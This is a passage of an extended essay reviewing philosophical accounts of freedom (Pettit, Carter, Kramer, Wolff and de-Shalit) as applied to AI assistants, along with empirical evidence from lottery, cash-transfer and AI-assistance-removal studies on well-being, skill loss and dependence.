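Ian Carter, in *How Are Power and Freedom Related?*, and Matthew Kramer, in *Liberty and Domination* (both 2008), reply that a simpler theory can explain what is wrong in these cases. They hold that people are unfree to the extent that others prevent them from acting, or probably would if they tried to act. On their view, a person's freedom depends on the range of actions the person could perform in combination, not just one at a time.

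A slave whose master demands respect may be able to go to the market or to insult the master, but probably can't insult the master and then go to the market. The master's power already makes the slave less free by removing many such combinations of actions. If a master would not interfere whatever the slave did, Carter and Kramer see no further loss of freedom. They can still condemn the arrangement for other reasons, such as the insult of treating a person as property.

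Kramer illustrates this with a gentle giant who is strong enough to rule everyone around him but prefers to live alone in the hills. He has no wish to interfere with anyone, and his neighbours live as before. Kramer thinks it strange to say that the giant makes them less free. Pettit seems to have to say that he does, unless the neighbours can keep him in check.

Pettit answered in *Republican Freedom* (2008) that the probability of interference is the wrong thing to measure. If a low probability were enough, people could make themselves freer by getting better at pleasing those with power over them, which would leave in place the power that he considers the problem. Carter and Kramer can respond that having to flatter reduces freedom on their view too, because people who must flatter can't do what they want without flattering first. This response works well for a master who needs flattery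 but not for one who is kind regardless, and there the two sides disagree about whether the person under the master's power is any less free.

Thomas Simpson raises another objection to Pettit in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). A large enough group of people could always overpower any individual, including those meant to enforce the law. If a mere capacity to interfere makes someone unfree, nobody can ever be free. Pettit's usual answer is that a crowd that might organize is not yet an agent, so it has no will for anyone to be subject to. This is only partly convincing, because it counts the possibility that a kind master might have a change of heart but ignores the possibility that a mob might form, even though the mob could be more likely.

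A numerical example shows how far the views diverge. Suppose a resident stands in a corridor with eight rooms off it. They ask an assistant to open one of the doors, and if the request fails they stay in the corridor. If each request fails with probability *ε*, their empowerment is (1 - *ε*) × log₂(8) bits. Now compare two assistants, with invented figures:

| | Discretionary assistant | Bound assistant |
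|---|---|---|
| Why a request might fail | The developer may refuse for any reason | A lock jams |
| Who can stop a deliberate refusal | Nobody | A court, at the resident's request |
| Chance that a request fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Empowerment | 2.9997 bits | 2.97 bits |
| Chance that ten requests in a row succeed | 99.9% | 90.4% |

Carter and Kramer would focus on what the resident can do without other people preventing it, so they would find almost nothing wrong with the discretionary assistant. They also would not count a jammed lock as a loss of freedom if no person caused it, although it leaves the resident less able to get about. Pettit would say that the developer of the discretionary assistant dominates the resident, and that the resident is free with the bound assistant, apart from the inconvenience of the locks. The empowerment measure treats both kinds of failure alike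 and scores the discretionary assistant slightly higher. Like Carter and Kramer's theory, it gives no weight to a power that nobody will use.

Neither philosophical view is an account of flourishing, and Schulz's results give some reason to think that people's well-being isn't closely tied to whether someone dominates them. Residents in the schedule group had no say over the visits, yet did as well as those who chose them. Knowing what would happen seems to have helped residents more than having power over it. But the visits were a small part of their lives and lasted only a short time.

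### Secure functionings

This kind of predictability is central to *Disadvantage* (2007), by the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit. The economist Amartya Sen had proposed judging how well people's lives go by their functionings, meaning what they manage to do and be, such as being well fed, healthy or part of a community. Wolff and de-Shalit add that it also matters how secure these functionings are. Two people may eat equally well this month, but if one has a permanent job and the other works for an employer who offers shifts from day to day, the second is worse off.

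Wolff and de-Shalit argue that insecurity can harm people even if they never lose anything. Insecure people worry, and may spend money or effort on precautions. They find it hard to plan because they don't know what they can count on. They may also have to put one functioning at risk to protect another, as when someone eats badly to pay the rent. Wolff and de-Shalit also point out that some losses lead to others. A person who loses their home may then lose their job and their friends, so a small risk of losing it can be more serious than a larger risk of losing something whose loss wouldn't lead to others.

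On this view, unlike Pettit's, it doesn't matter whether the threat comes from someone's will or from a power cut. Unlike on Carter and Kramer's view, two equally probable threats can be unequally bad. The resident may have to wait an hour for a repair if a lock jams, but may be stuck for good if the developer withdraws the assistant. So the bound assistant could give the resident more security than the discretionary one, even though requests to it fail a hundred times as often.

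The same reasoning applies to what people stop doing because they have help. Someone who uses an assistant to translate menus on holiday can manage without it, but someone who has moved abroad and uses it to talk to their doctor, employer and landlord could lose several functionings at once if it were withdrawn. They would be more secure if they also learned some of the language or knew a neighbour who could interpret. Security therefore depends partly on skill and resources, even if the assistant never fails.

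It is hard to say how much security people need. Nothing is perfectly secure, and a person with keys can lose them or become too ill to turn them. Sometimes an assistant will be the more secure option, such as for someone whose eyesight is failing. Wolff and de-Shalit's approach would be to compare the assistant with the alternatives the person really has, instead of assuming that doing without help is always safer.

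### Who can hold an assistant in check

These views have different implications for an assistant, depending on whether its user, its developer or a court can constrain it.

A user who can constrain their assistant may be free in Pettit's sense even when it refuses to obey them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and asks them to return it only at 24 hours' notice. A friend who refuses to hand over the key at once interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because he set the terms and can change them. An assistant that blocks gambling sites at its user's request is in the same position. If the developer can quietly overrule the user's settings, however, the user's control depends on the developer's willingness to leave those settings alone.

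An off switch protects users from an assistant that does too much, but it doesn't protect them from losing the assistant. For that they would need, for example, a copy that runs on their own computer, or records that another assistant could use. Either would make their functionings more secure. By Pettit's standard, being able to switch easily to a rival would also reduce the developer's power over users, since a threat to withdraw the service would then have little effect. Carter and Kramer would count these measures as gains in freedom only to the extent that they made other people less likely to prevent users from doing things.

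When only the developer can constrain the assistant, Carter and Kramer would judge users' freedom by how the developer is likely to behave. A company with a good record and strong commercial reasons to keep its users happy might leave them almost as free as people who need no assistant. Pettit would regard such a company as a kind master, and a public promise never to withdraw the service wouldn't change that unless users could hold the company to it. Wolff and de-Shalit would add that good intentions don't make users secure, because a well-meaning company can still go bankrupt.

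Pettit's theory most clearly favours a promise that a court can enforce, provided that users can afford to bring a case and the court is itself subject to checks. A court or regulator with unlimited power to order an assistant's removal could also take away users' control at will. For Carter and Kramer, the law helps only if it changes someone's behaviour, for example by deterring the developer from interfering.

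Courts are also slow. A user who wins a case after eight months has gone eight months without help, which may be long enough to lose a job or a home. Wolff and de-Shalit's view therefore supports rules that apply before any case begins, such as a long notice period or a duty to keep the service running until the user has a replacement. A notice period would do little to reduce domination, because the developer could still withdraw the assistant. But it would let users know what was coming and plan for it, as residents in Schulz's schedule group could.

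Empowerment objectives could account for some of these risks by penalizing the chance that the assistant fails. The penalty would have to depend on how often failures happen, how long they last, and what the person can do in the meantime. Even then, it would not distinguish a developer who can't withdraw the assistant from one who can but never will.

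## Unearned resources: evidence from lotteries and cash transfers

The strongest evidence that people can benefit from control they haven't earned comes from studies of lottery winners and cash transfers. A lottery winner has done nothing but buy a ticket and has no more skill than before, yet can suddenly afford to move house, leave a bad job or help a relative. Economists have surveyed winners many years later, and have also run large experiments that give people cash at random. These studies don't measure control in bits, and are relevant only because money increases what people can do.

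### Swedish lottery winners

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. The players had won a total of $277 million after tax.

People who buy lottery tickets may differ from people who don't, so the researchers compared players whose winnings differed only by luck. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with four non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. In the other, every player had already won something, and a further draw decided how much, so they compared large prizes with small ones. The effects of each $100,000, in standard deviations, were:

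| Outcome | Effect of $100,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | -0.01 to 0.04 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | -0.02 to 0.04 |

Winning increased life satisfaction, but only slightly. On the survey's scale from 0 to 10, $100,000 added about 0.07 points, so a prize of $500,000 would add roughly a third of a point if the effect grew in proportion. The effect showed no sign of fading, and was 0.058 among people who had won at least 11 years earlier. Winners generally spent the money slowly and cut their working hours only modestly, so most still had some of it left.

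A famous 1978 study compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 other people and found no significant difference in happiness. Lindqvist and colleagues converted its result to their own units and got 0.014, almost the same as their own estimate of 0.016. However, the 1978 study didn't measure life satisfaction, and its sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

We can also use the Swedish study to compare the slope in a survey with the gain from an actual grant, as we needed to do in the invented model. Lindqvist and colleagues treated each prize as an income spread over 20 years, which turns $100,000 into about $6,000 a year. They then used survey data to estimate how much higher well-being usually is among people with that much extra income. Lottery money raised life satisfaction by about as much as the survey pattern predicted, but it improved happiness and mental health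 by only about a third of the predicted amount.

The shortfall has at least two possible explanations. Earning an income may do people good in ways that a prize doesn't, or cheerful and healthy people may earn more in the first place. The study can't separate these. But the result for life satisfaction counts against the view that earning is essential, because winners got about the full expected benefit without it. The poorest third of players were an exception, as their gains fell short of the survey pattern even for life satisfaction.

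### Where control came from and whether it lasts

The word "earned" conflates where control came from with whether it lasts. A lottery winner did nothing to earn the prize but can keep it, while an employee may work for years to get a company car and still have to return it on leaving the job.

| | Lasts without anyone's continued help | Ends if someone stops providing it |
|---|---|---|
| **Gained by the person's own effort** | A trade they have learned | A company car that came with a promotion |
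| **Given to them** | A lottery prize | An assistant that opens doors on request |

The Swedish lottery result is evidence that people can benefit from lasting resources they did nothing to earn. A lottery prize counts as self-won control because it is a lasting resource, so the result is not evidence that assistant-granted control is as good as self-won control.

Lotteries and one-off grants provide evidence about lasting gifts. Monthly payments are more like the control an AI assistant grants, since whoever sends them can stop, but researchers have mostly measured people while the payments were still arriving. The nursing home visits that ended remain the closest thing to a test of what happens afterwards. None of these experiments tests control that people earned, because researchers can't randomly assign the experience of having earned something. The case for earning therefore still depends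 on surveys and psychological theory.

### Cash in poorer countries

A few hundred dollars matters far more to a family that sometimes goes without food than to a typical Swedish lottery player. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022), the main summary of research on such families, combined 45 studies covering 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. After an average of two years, cash had slightly improved people's mental health and satisfaction with life, and larger transfers had larger effects.

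An earlier version of the review put the average effect at 0.10 standard deviations, meaning the typical recipient did better than about 54% of people who received nothing. Romero (2021) reports a similar effect in poorer countries (0.115) and a smaller one in rich countries (0.067). Part of that gap exists because programmes in poorer countries more often give unconditional cash or assets such as livestock, and both have larger effects everywhere.

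Critics of aid have long worried that people who can count on unearned support will stop trying. *Great Expectations* (Adhvaryu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Uganda with 2,170 clients of HIV clinics. Some received about $135, or two months' income for a typical household. Others received only a promise of the same sum a year later, and a comparison group received neither.

The promise alone made people work longer hours and earn higher business profits. Eleven months later, just before the money arrived, they were working more, eating better and spending more than the comparison group. Their gains were about half as large as those of people who had received the cash at the start. Adhvaryu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the promise worked like insurance. Someone who might otherwise be afraid to start selling fruit by the roadside can take the risk if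 they know money is coming.

People don't respond to money this way everywhere. Adhvaryu and colleagues cite two recent American studies in which cash led at least some recipients to work less. But the Ugandan result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that dependable help reduces effort.

### The same money, paid in three ways

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, varied how long support would last by randomly assigning 295 Kenyan villages to four groups. In three of the groups, the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult. The long-term group would get $0.75 a day for 12 years, and the short-term group would get the same amount for two years. The lump-sum group received about $500 over two months. The fourth group received nothing.

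The researchers surveyed households shortly before the two-year payments ended, when all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount. The table shows how each differed from the villages that received nothing:

| Payment | Depression (0 to 60) | Rating of own life (0 to 10) | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly for 12 years | -1.97 | +0.20 | -0.20 |
| Monthly for 2 years | -1.73 | +0.22 | -0.07 |
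| Lump sum | -1.03 | +0.21 | -0.09 |
| *Average in unpaid villages* | *16.43* | *4.39* | *16.75* |

All three groups were less depressed and rated their lives about a fifth of a point higher. The lump sum reduced depression about half as much as the long-term payments, although it had raised incomes the most. Banerjee and colleagues think the lump-sum households may have worried because they had already made their investments and had nothing more to fall back on. A simpler explanation is that the other two groups felt better because they had been paid within the last month.

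The most useful comparison here is between the long-term and short-term groups. They had received the same monthly payments up to that point, and differed only in whether the money would continue for another ten years or stop within months. The two groups rated their lives about equally, although the short-term group should have felt worse if the prospect of losing support spoils its benefits. The difference in depression could easily be due to chance, though a true difference of about a point is also possible. The promise of future money seems to have affected what people did more than how they felt. Long-term villages gained about ten new businesses each, compared with about three in short-term villages, although this difference too could be due to chance.

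The last column shows that sense of control fell slightly in all three groups, and most among the people whose depression improved most. Banerjee and colleagues remark that long-term payments seem to disempower households while making them happier. Perhaps people who will live partly on a charity's money for 12 years come to feel less in control of their lives, and this does them no great harm. But the drop was about 1% of the average score and only marginally significant, so it may not be a real effect. Either way, the payments did not relieve depression by making people feel more in control.

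The gains from a gift can also disappear while the giver keeps paying. A follow-up study, *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020), found that recipients had lost the extra income from the businesses they had started, though they were still somewhat less hungry, sick and depressed than people in villages that received no payments. People own a business in a way that they don't own a monthly payment, but the business isn't necessarily a more secure source of income.

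Evidence on the long-term effects of gifts is mostly about earnings. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes a Ugandan programme that gave young people one-off grants of about $375 each. Recipients earned more than non-recipients for the first four years, but by the ninth year non-recipients had largely caught up. The gap reopened in the twelfth year, during the pandemic, when men who had received a grant earned 22% more and were better able to keep their jobs. GiveDirectly raises money for cash transfers, so it has an incentive to present the results favourably. Recipients lost their lead because other people's earnings rose, whereas the nursing home residents themselves declined after their visitors left.

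### A thousand dollars a month in the United States

The American evidence is less encouraging. In a trial by the research organization OpenResearch, 1,000 low-income adults received $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the effects on their health.

In the first year, people who received the larger sum were much less stressed and distressed, so a one-year trial would have reported a success. By the second year, there was no significant difference between the groups. Averaged over the whole trial, the data rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations.

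The benefits may have faded because the money stopped making as much practical difference, rather than because recipients got used to it. Their ability to afford enough food followed the same course, with a large improvement in the first year and none by the end. People can get used to feeling secure, but not to going without enough food. The first year also fell during the pandemic, when spare cash may have been unusually valuable.

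Physical health didn't improve either. Miller and colleagues compared this result with the well-known correlation between income and health, and the improvement that the correlation predicts lies well outside their confidence interval. This is direct evidence that a grant can have a smaller effect than the correlation predicts, as in the invented model, although it concerns income and physical health instead of control and flourishing.

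The American mental health result is consistent with the Swedish one. Over three years, the two American groups differed by $950 × 36 = $34,200. At the Swedish rate of 0.013 standard deviations per $100,000, that sum would improve mental health by about 0.004 standard deviations, far less than the 0.028 that the American trial can't rule out. Neither study found a clear lasting effect of money on mental health, but the Swedish study found a clear gain in life satisfaction. So in rich countries, unearned money seems to make people judge their lives more favourably without much changing how they feel from day to day.

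### What recipients hear about the money

A gift's effect may depend on what recipients think it implies about them. Thomas, Otis and colleagues tested this in *The Meaning of Money Matters* with 565 residents of informal settlements in Nairobi. They gave everyone the same sum, about two days' wages, but varied how they described the organization it came from. In one description, the organization's aim was to reduce hardship among "the poor". In another, it was to enable individuals to pursue their goals and become financially independent, and in a third, to enable people to support those they care about and help their communities grow.

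*Beyond “The Poor”* (2024), a FinDev Gateway article by members of the research team, reports that people who heard about relieving poverty did worst. They had less confidence in their own abilities (self-efficacy) and expected more stigma than people who heard about community. They were also less likely to choose to learn business skills when offered six videos, two about running a business and four for entertainment.

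Calling the money empowerment was not enough. Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020) reports that the message about individual goals had no significant effect on stigma or on which videos people chose. Thomas thinks the community message worked because residents of these crowded neighbourhoods depend heavily on one another, so they can do well only if the people around them do too. The experiment doesn't show whether the effects last, because the researchers measured people's reactions soon after they heard the message. Choosing a video is also very different from starting a business. But since everyone received the same amount of money, the differences must have come from how people interpreted it.

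### From money to an assistant's help

People who receive cash still have to put it to use. Kenyans who opened a shop with their payments had to choose the stock, set prices and deal with customers. In the long-term villages, people worked about 100 fewer hours a year for wages and about 100 more in their own non-farm businesses, and their total hours did not fall. The money removed an obstacle to their effort, whereas an assistant that ran the shop would replace that effort. The cash experiments provide no evidence about the effects of such replacement. They are a better guide to help that supplies a missing part of someone's own project, such as translating a supplier's contract for a shopkeeper who then decides whether to sign it.

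Recipients also decide for themselves what to spend cash on, whereas an assistant may do some of the choosing. Self-determination theory suggests that this should matter, but one Kenyan trial found little sign that it does. *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* describes how researchers asked people how much they valued an aid programme compared with cash, then gave each person one or the other at random. The programmes offered poultry, farm supplies or farming advice, and the cash equalled the programme's cost. People who got the option they valued more were no better off in consumption, psychological well-being or feelings of autonomy, and the trial was large enough to rule out any meaningful difference. This counts against the idea that help does good only if people choose its form. But a donor who picks chickens for someone makes one decision and leaves all the later ones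 to the recipient, while an assistant could be making decisions for its user every day.

People can also save money. Households in the long-term Kenyan villages paid about $190 a year more (adjusted for local prices) into savings clubs, whose members pool small contributions and take turns to receive the pot. This turned payments that a charity could stop into sums the households owned. People can't save up an assistant's help in this way, but they can use it to get something that lasts. A tenant might use an assistant to study for an electrician's licence, or to win back a deposit from a landlord. If the assistant then disappeared, the tenant would still have the licence or the money. A tenant who had used it only to answer the landlord's letters would have to answer the next one without its help.

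## Experiments that give people AI help and then remove it

Unlike a gift of money, an assistant that does a task for someone takes away a chance to practise it. Since 2023, researchers have tested the effects by letting people work with AI, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it. People who had help mostly do worse on their own immediately afterwards, especially if they used the AI to get answers. The evidence on experienced workers is more mixed. Nearly all of these studies measured skill or effort, and hardly any measured how people's lives were going.

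### Fractions and reading questions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the clearest tests of what happens when AI help is removed, in three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults. In one, people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones like 5/6 - 1/3. Some had a GPT-5 chatbot in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People in the AI group knew from the start that they wouldn't have it for some problems, but not which ones.

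Pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, and anyone could skip a problem with a click. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The other two experiments had the same structure, and each ended with three problems that nobody had AI for:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
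| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Experiment 1 probably overestimates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI. The people left in the comparison group were therefore probably better at fractions from the start than those left in the AI group.

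Experiment 2 fixed this with a short pretest that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The gap in skipping was not statistically significant, so the evidence that AI help makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems. Skipping did rise clearly in the reading experiment, which also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

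At least part of the gap is likely to be learning that didn't happen, so these results don't show that anyone forgot how to add fractions. The people who worked alone had just practised, and in experiment 2 one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem. People who had copied the answer to that problem had missed the practice.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might also try less hard. Instant answers may make unaided work feel slow, and people who never work alone don't find out what they can manage. The second idea resembles the revised theory of learned helplessness, in which people need chances to discover that their actions work. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Each session took about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

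### Answers, hints and explanations

At the end of experiment 2, 61% of people in the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers.

| Use of the chatbot | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Didn't use it | 89% | 7% |
| *Never had it (comparison group)* | *77%* | *7%* |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so we can't conclude from these results that answers do harm while hints are harmless. Those who ignored the chatbot worked in almost the same way as the comparison group, yet they solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for that group. They were probably more able or more motivated, even though pretest scores didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less motivated from the start.

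A stronger test assigns the kind of help at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The students attended a school in Turkey and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, each with a lesson, practice, and then an exam without help (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with their textbook and notes, and another with an ordinary chatbot called GPT Base. A third used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and followed teachers' instructions to give step-by-step hints instead of answers.

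During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group did about the same. Both sets of marks counted towards students' grades, so low stakes can't explain the GPT Base group's lower exam scores, though they might explain the losses in the online experiments.

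The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and students copied its mistakes. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which would remove that part of the harm. But the chatbot in the fraction experiments had the correct solutions, and people who used it still did worse afterwards.

Students who had used GPT Base believed they had learned as much as everyone else. Those who had used GPT Tutor believed they had done better than the others, but they hadn't. A questionnaire about how competent the students felt would therefore have missed the loss in the GPT Base group and shown a false gain in the GPT Tutor group.

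GPT Tutor prevented a loss without producing a gain, but other trials of hints have found gains. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without help, although the two hint groups didn't differ significantly. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* also reports that AI helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning when it could discuss strategy but not supply answers.

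A full answer may also do little harm if the person then studies it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library new to all of them. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations). They also hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, a slightly wider gap than 4.15 points implies.

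Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked. Four people let the assistant write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others, who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their errors, averaged 24% and were the slowest. Seven asked only about concepts and averaged 65%, much like the people without AI. The two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood had the highest average, 86%. Two people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and they too had chosen their own approach, but their results suggest that the effort someone makes to understand may matter more than whether they receive an answer or a hint.

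Getting people to make that effort could be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which gave more explicit instructions, about a quarter still did. Similarly, a pupil whose AI tutor gives only hints can easily open another chatbot.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Pupils and programmers who are new to a subject mainly risk missing a chance to learn. To find out whether people lose skills they have had for years, researchers have mostly studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

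*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years of experience. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients. In the three months afterwards, when they were also using AI for other patients, the figure was 22.4%.

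The comparison was not randomized, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the season or the mix of patients could explain the decline. The number of advanced adenomas per patient barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any growths the doctors missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones. The doctors also still had AI on other days, so the study tested switching back and forth more than removal.

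Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, did take the AI away. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 more experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

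AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse than at the start. This is somewhat reassuring, but the less experienced doctors were also gaining practice over many months, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points.

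Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. They cite another study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for the software to mark something, they might have searched less carefully without it but still been just as able to recognize a growth.

Some doctors may even improve. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a medical journal editorial, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The study covered a single hospital, and the research team included developers of the software.

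### Three years of mathematics practice

Experiments that last an hour can't show what years of AI use do to people. Liu and colleagues cite one randomized trial, by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who did coursework with AI had lasting losses. But *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the results of shorter and longer studies. This provides no evidence that the effects steadily build up, though it doesn't rule that out.

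Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for long-term effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% in college, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. There was no detectable change in the fifth grade.

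The records don't show who used AI, so Rismanchian and colleagues had to infer it. On a related placement test, students sped up on word problems only when nobody was supervising them, which is hard to explain unless many were getting help. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. If 70% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, this means about 64% did. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

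Rismanchian and colleagues consider this reversal very hard to explain without AI. But the two results could have different causes. Students may use AI when unsupervised, while their skill at word problems declines for another reason, such as weaker reading. The supervised result also comes from only 6,698 answers, out of the millions of records in the study. Still, it fits the classroom experiment in Turkey and suggests that the loss there was not limited to one school or a few lessons.

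Evidence of this kind is rare. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that controlled experiments can measure whether people become more skilled, but only on a small scale, and that usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned. Neither method usually shows what people did with the time they saved. A student who hurried through word problems to practise the violin might have made a good trade, like those Margret Baltes described among older people.

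### Motivation and the sense of control

Self-determination theory predicts that people can gain influence over results while feeling less responsible for them. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported four online experiments that come close to testing this. The 3,562 participants did tasks such as writing an email or a performance review, with or without AI, and then did a different task alone. AI improved the work it was used for, but the people who had used it did no better on the next task.

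According to the researchers' summary, which the American Association for Physician Leadership republished, people who switched from working with AI to working alone reported an average 11% drop in intrinsic motivation (wanting to do a task for its own sake) and a 20% rise in boredom. People who worked alone throughout stayed about the same. Using AI also lowered people's sense of control over their work, but this sense recovered when they went back to working alone.

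People produced better emails and reviews with AI, but felt less in control while producing them. The surveys that link control with flourishing mostly measured this sense of control. An assistant could therefore raise a person's empowerment score while lowering the sense of control that predicts flourishing.

However, motivation fell just as the sense of control was returning, so a lack of felt control can't easily explain the boredom. Writing alone may have seemed tedious after such an easy task. It is unclear how long the boredom lasted.

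How people share work with AI seems to affect how they feel about the work. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of writing a 1,000-word creative piece. People were less satisfied, wrote worse pieces and saved no time when the AI took the lead and they mainly approved or rejected its suggestions. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, however, programmers reported high enjoyment whether or not they had the AI assistant.

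These measures cover only how people felt about a single task. Being bored for an hour at work doesn't mean a person's life is going badly, and someone who gets home earlier because of AI may be happier overall.

### Dependence in ordinary conversations

Outside experiments, people use AI for many things, including decisions about their relationships and health. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They looked for signs of disempowerment, which they define differently from a low score in bits. They count a conversation as disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

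Conversations with a severe risk of this were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a person's view of reality, made up 0.076% of the total, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Some people asked Claude for the exact wording of every message in a romance, over 50 or more exchanges. A few later regretted sending what Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

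Those people had more control in the formal sense, since they could send messages they might never have managed to write. But the messages didn't express what they wanted to say. This problem arises while the assistant is still available, so a removal test wouldn't detect it.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much people relied on Claude. They classed reliance as severe when people couldn't function without Claude, and more than 1 in 10,000 conversations fell into that category. But they couldn't follow anyone over time, so they couldn't tell whether Claude had made these people dependent or whether people who were already struggling had turned to it. Claude did the rating, although its ratings were usually close to human judgments.

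Users' approval is a poor safeguard against these risks. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. They may not have noticed a problem, like the Turkish students who thought they had learned as much as their classmates, or they may have preferred to let someone else decide.

### When the help stays

Many people will keep their assistant, so they may never miss a skill they have lost. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when someone loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation, because the person can still see the world accurately and act on their values. A sailor whose receiver fails far from land might need the old skill, but for most people the exchange is a good one.

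In colonoscopy, whether AI improves detection overall can depend on how often it is available. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. If AI also causes the 6-point loss that Budzyń and colleagues found in examinations without it, a hospital that used AI for a share *x* of its patients would gain 8*x* points on average and lose 6(1 - *x*). Its overall detection rate would rise only if it used AI for more than about 43% of patients.

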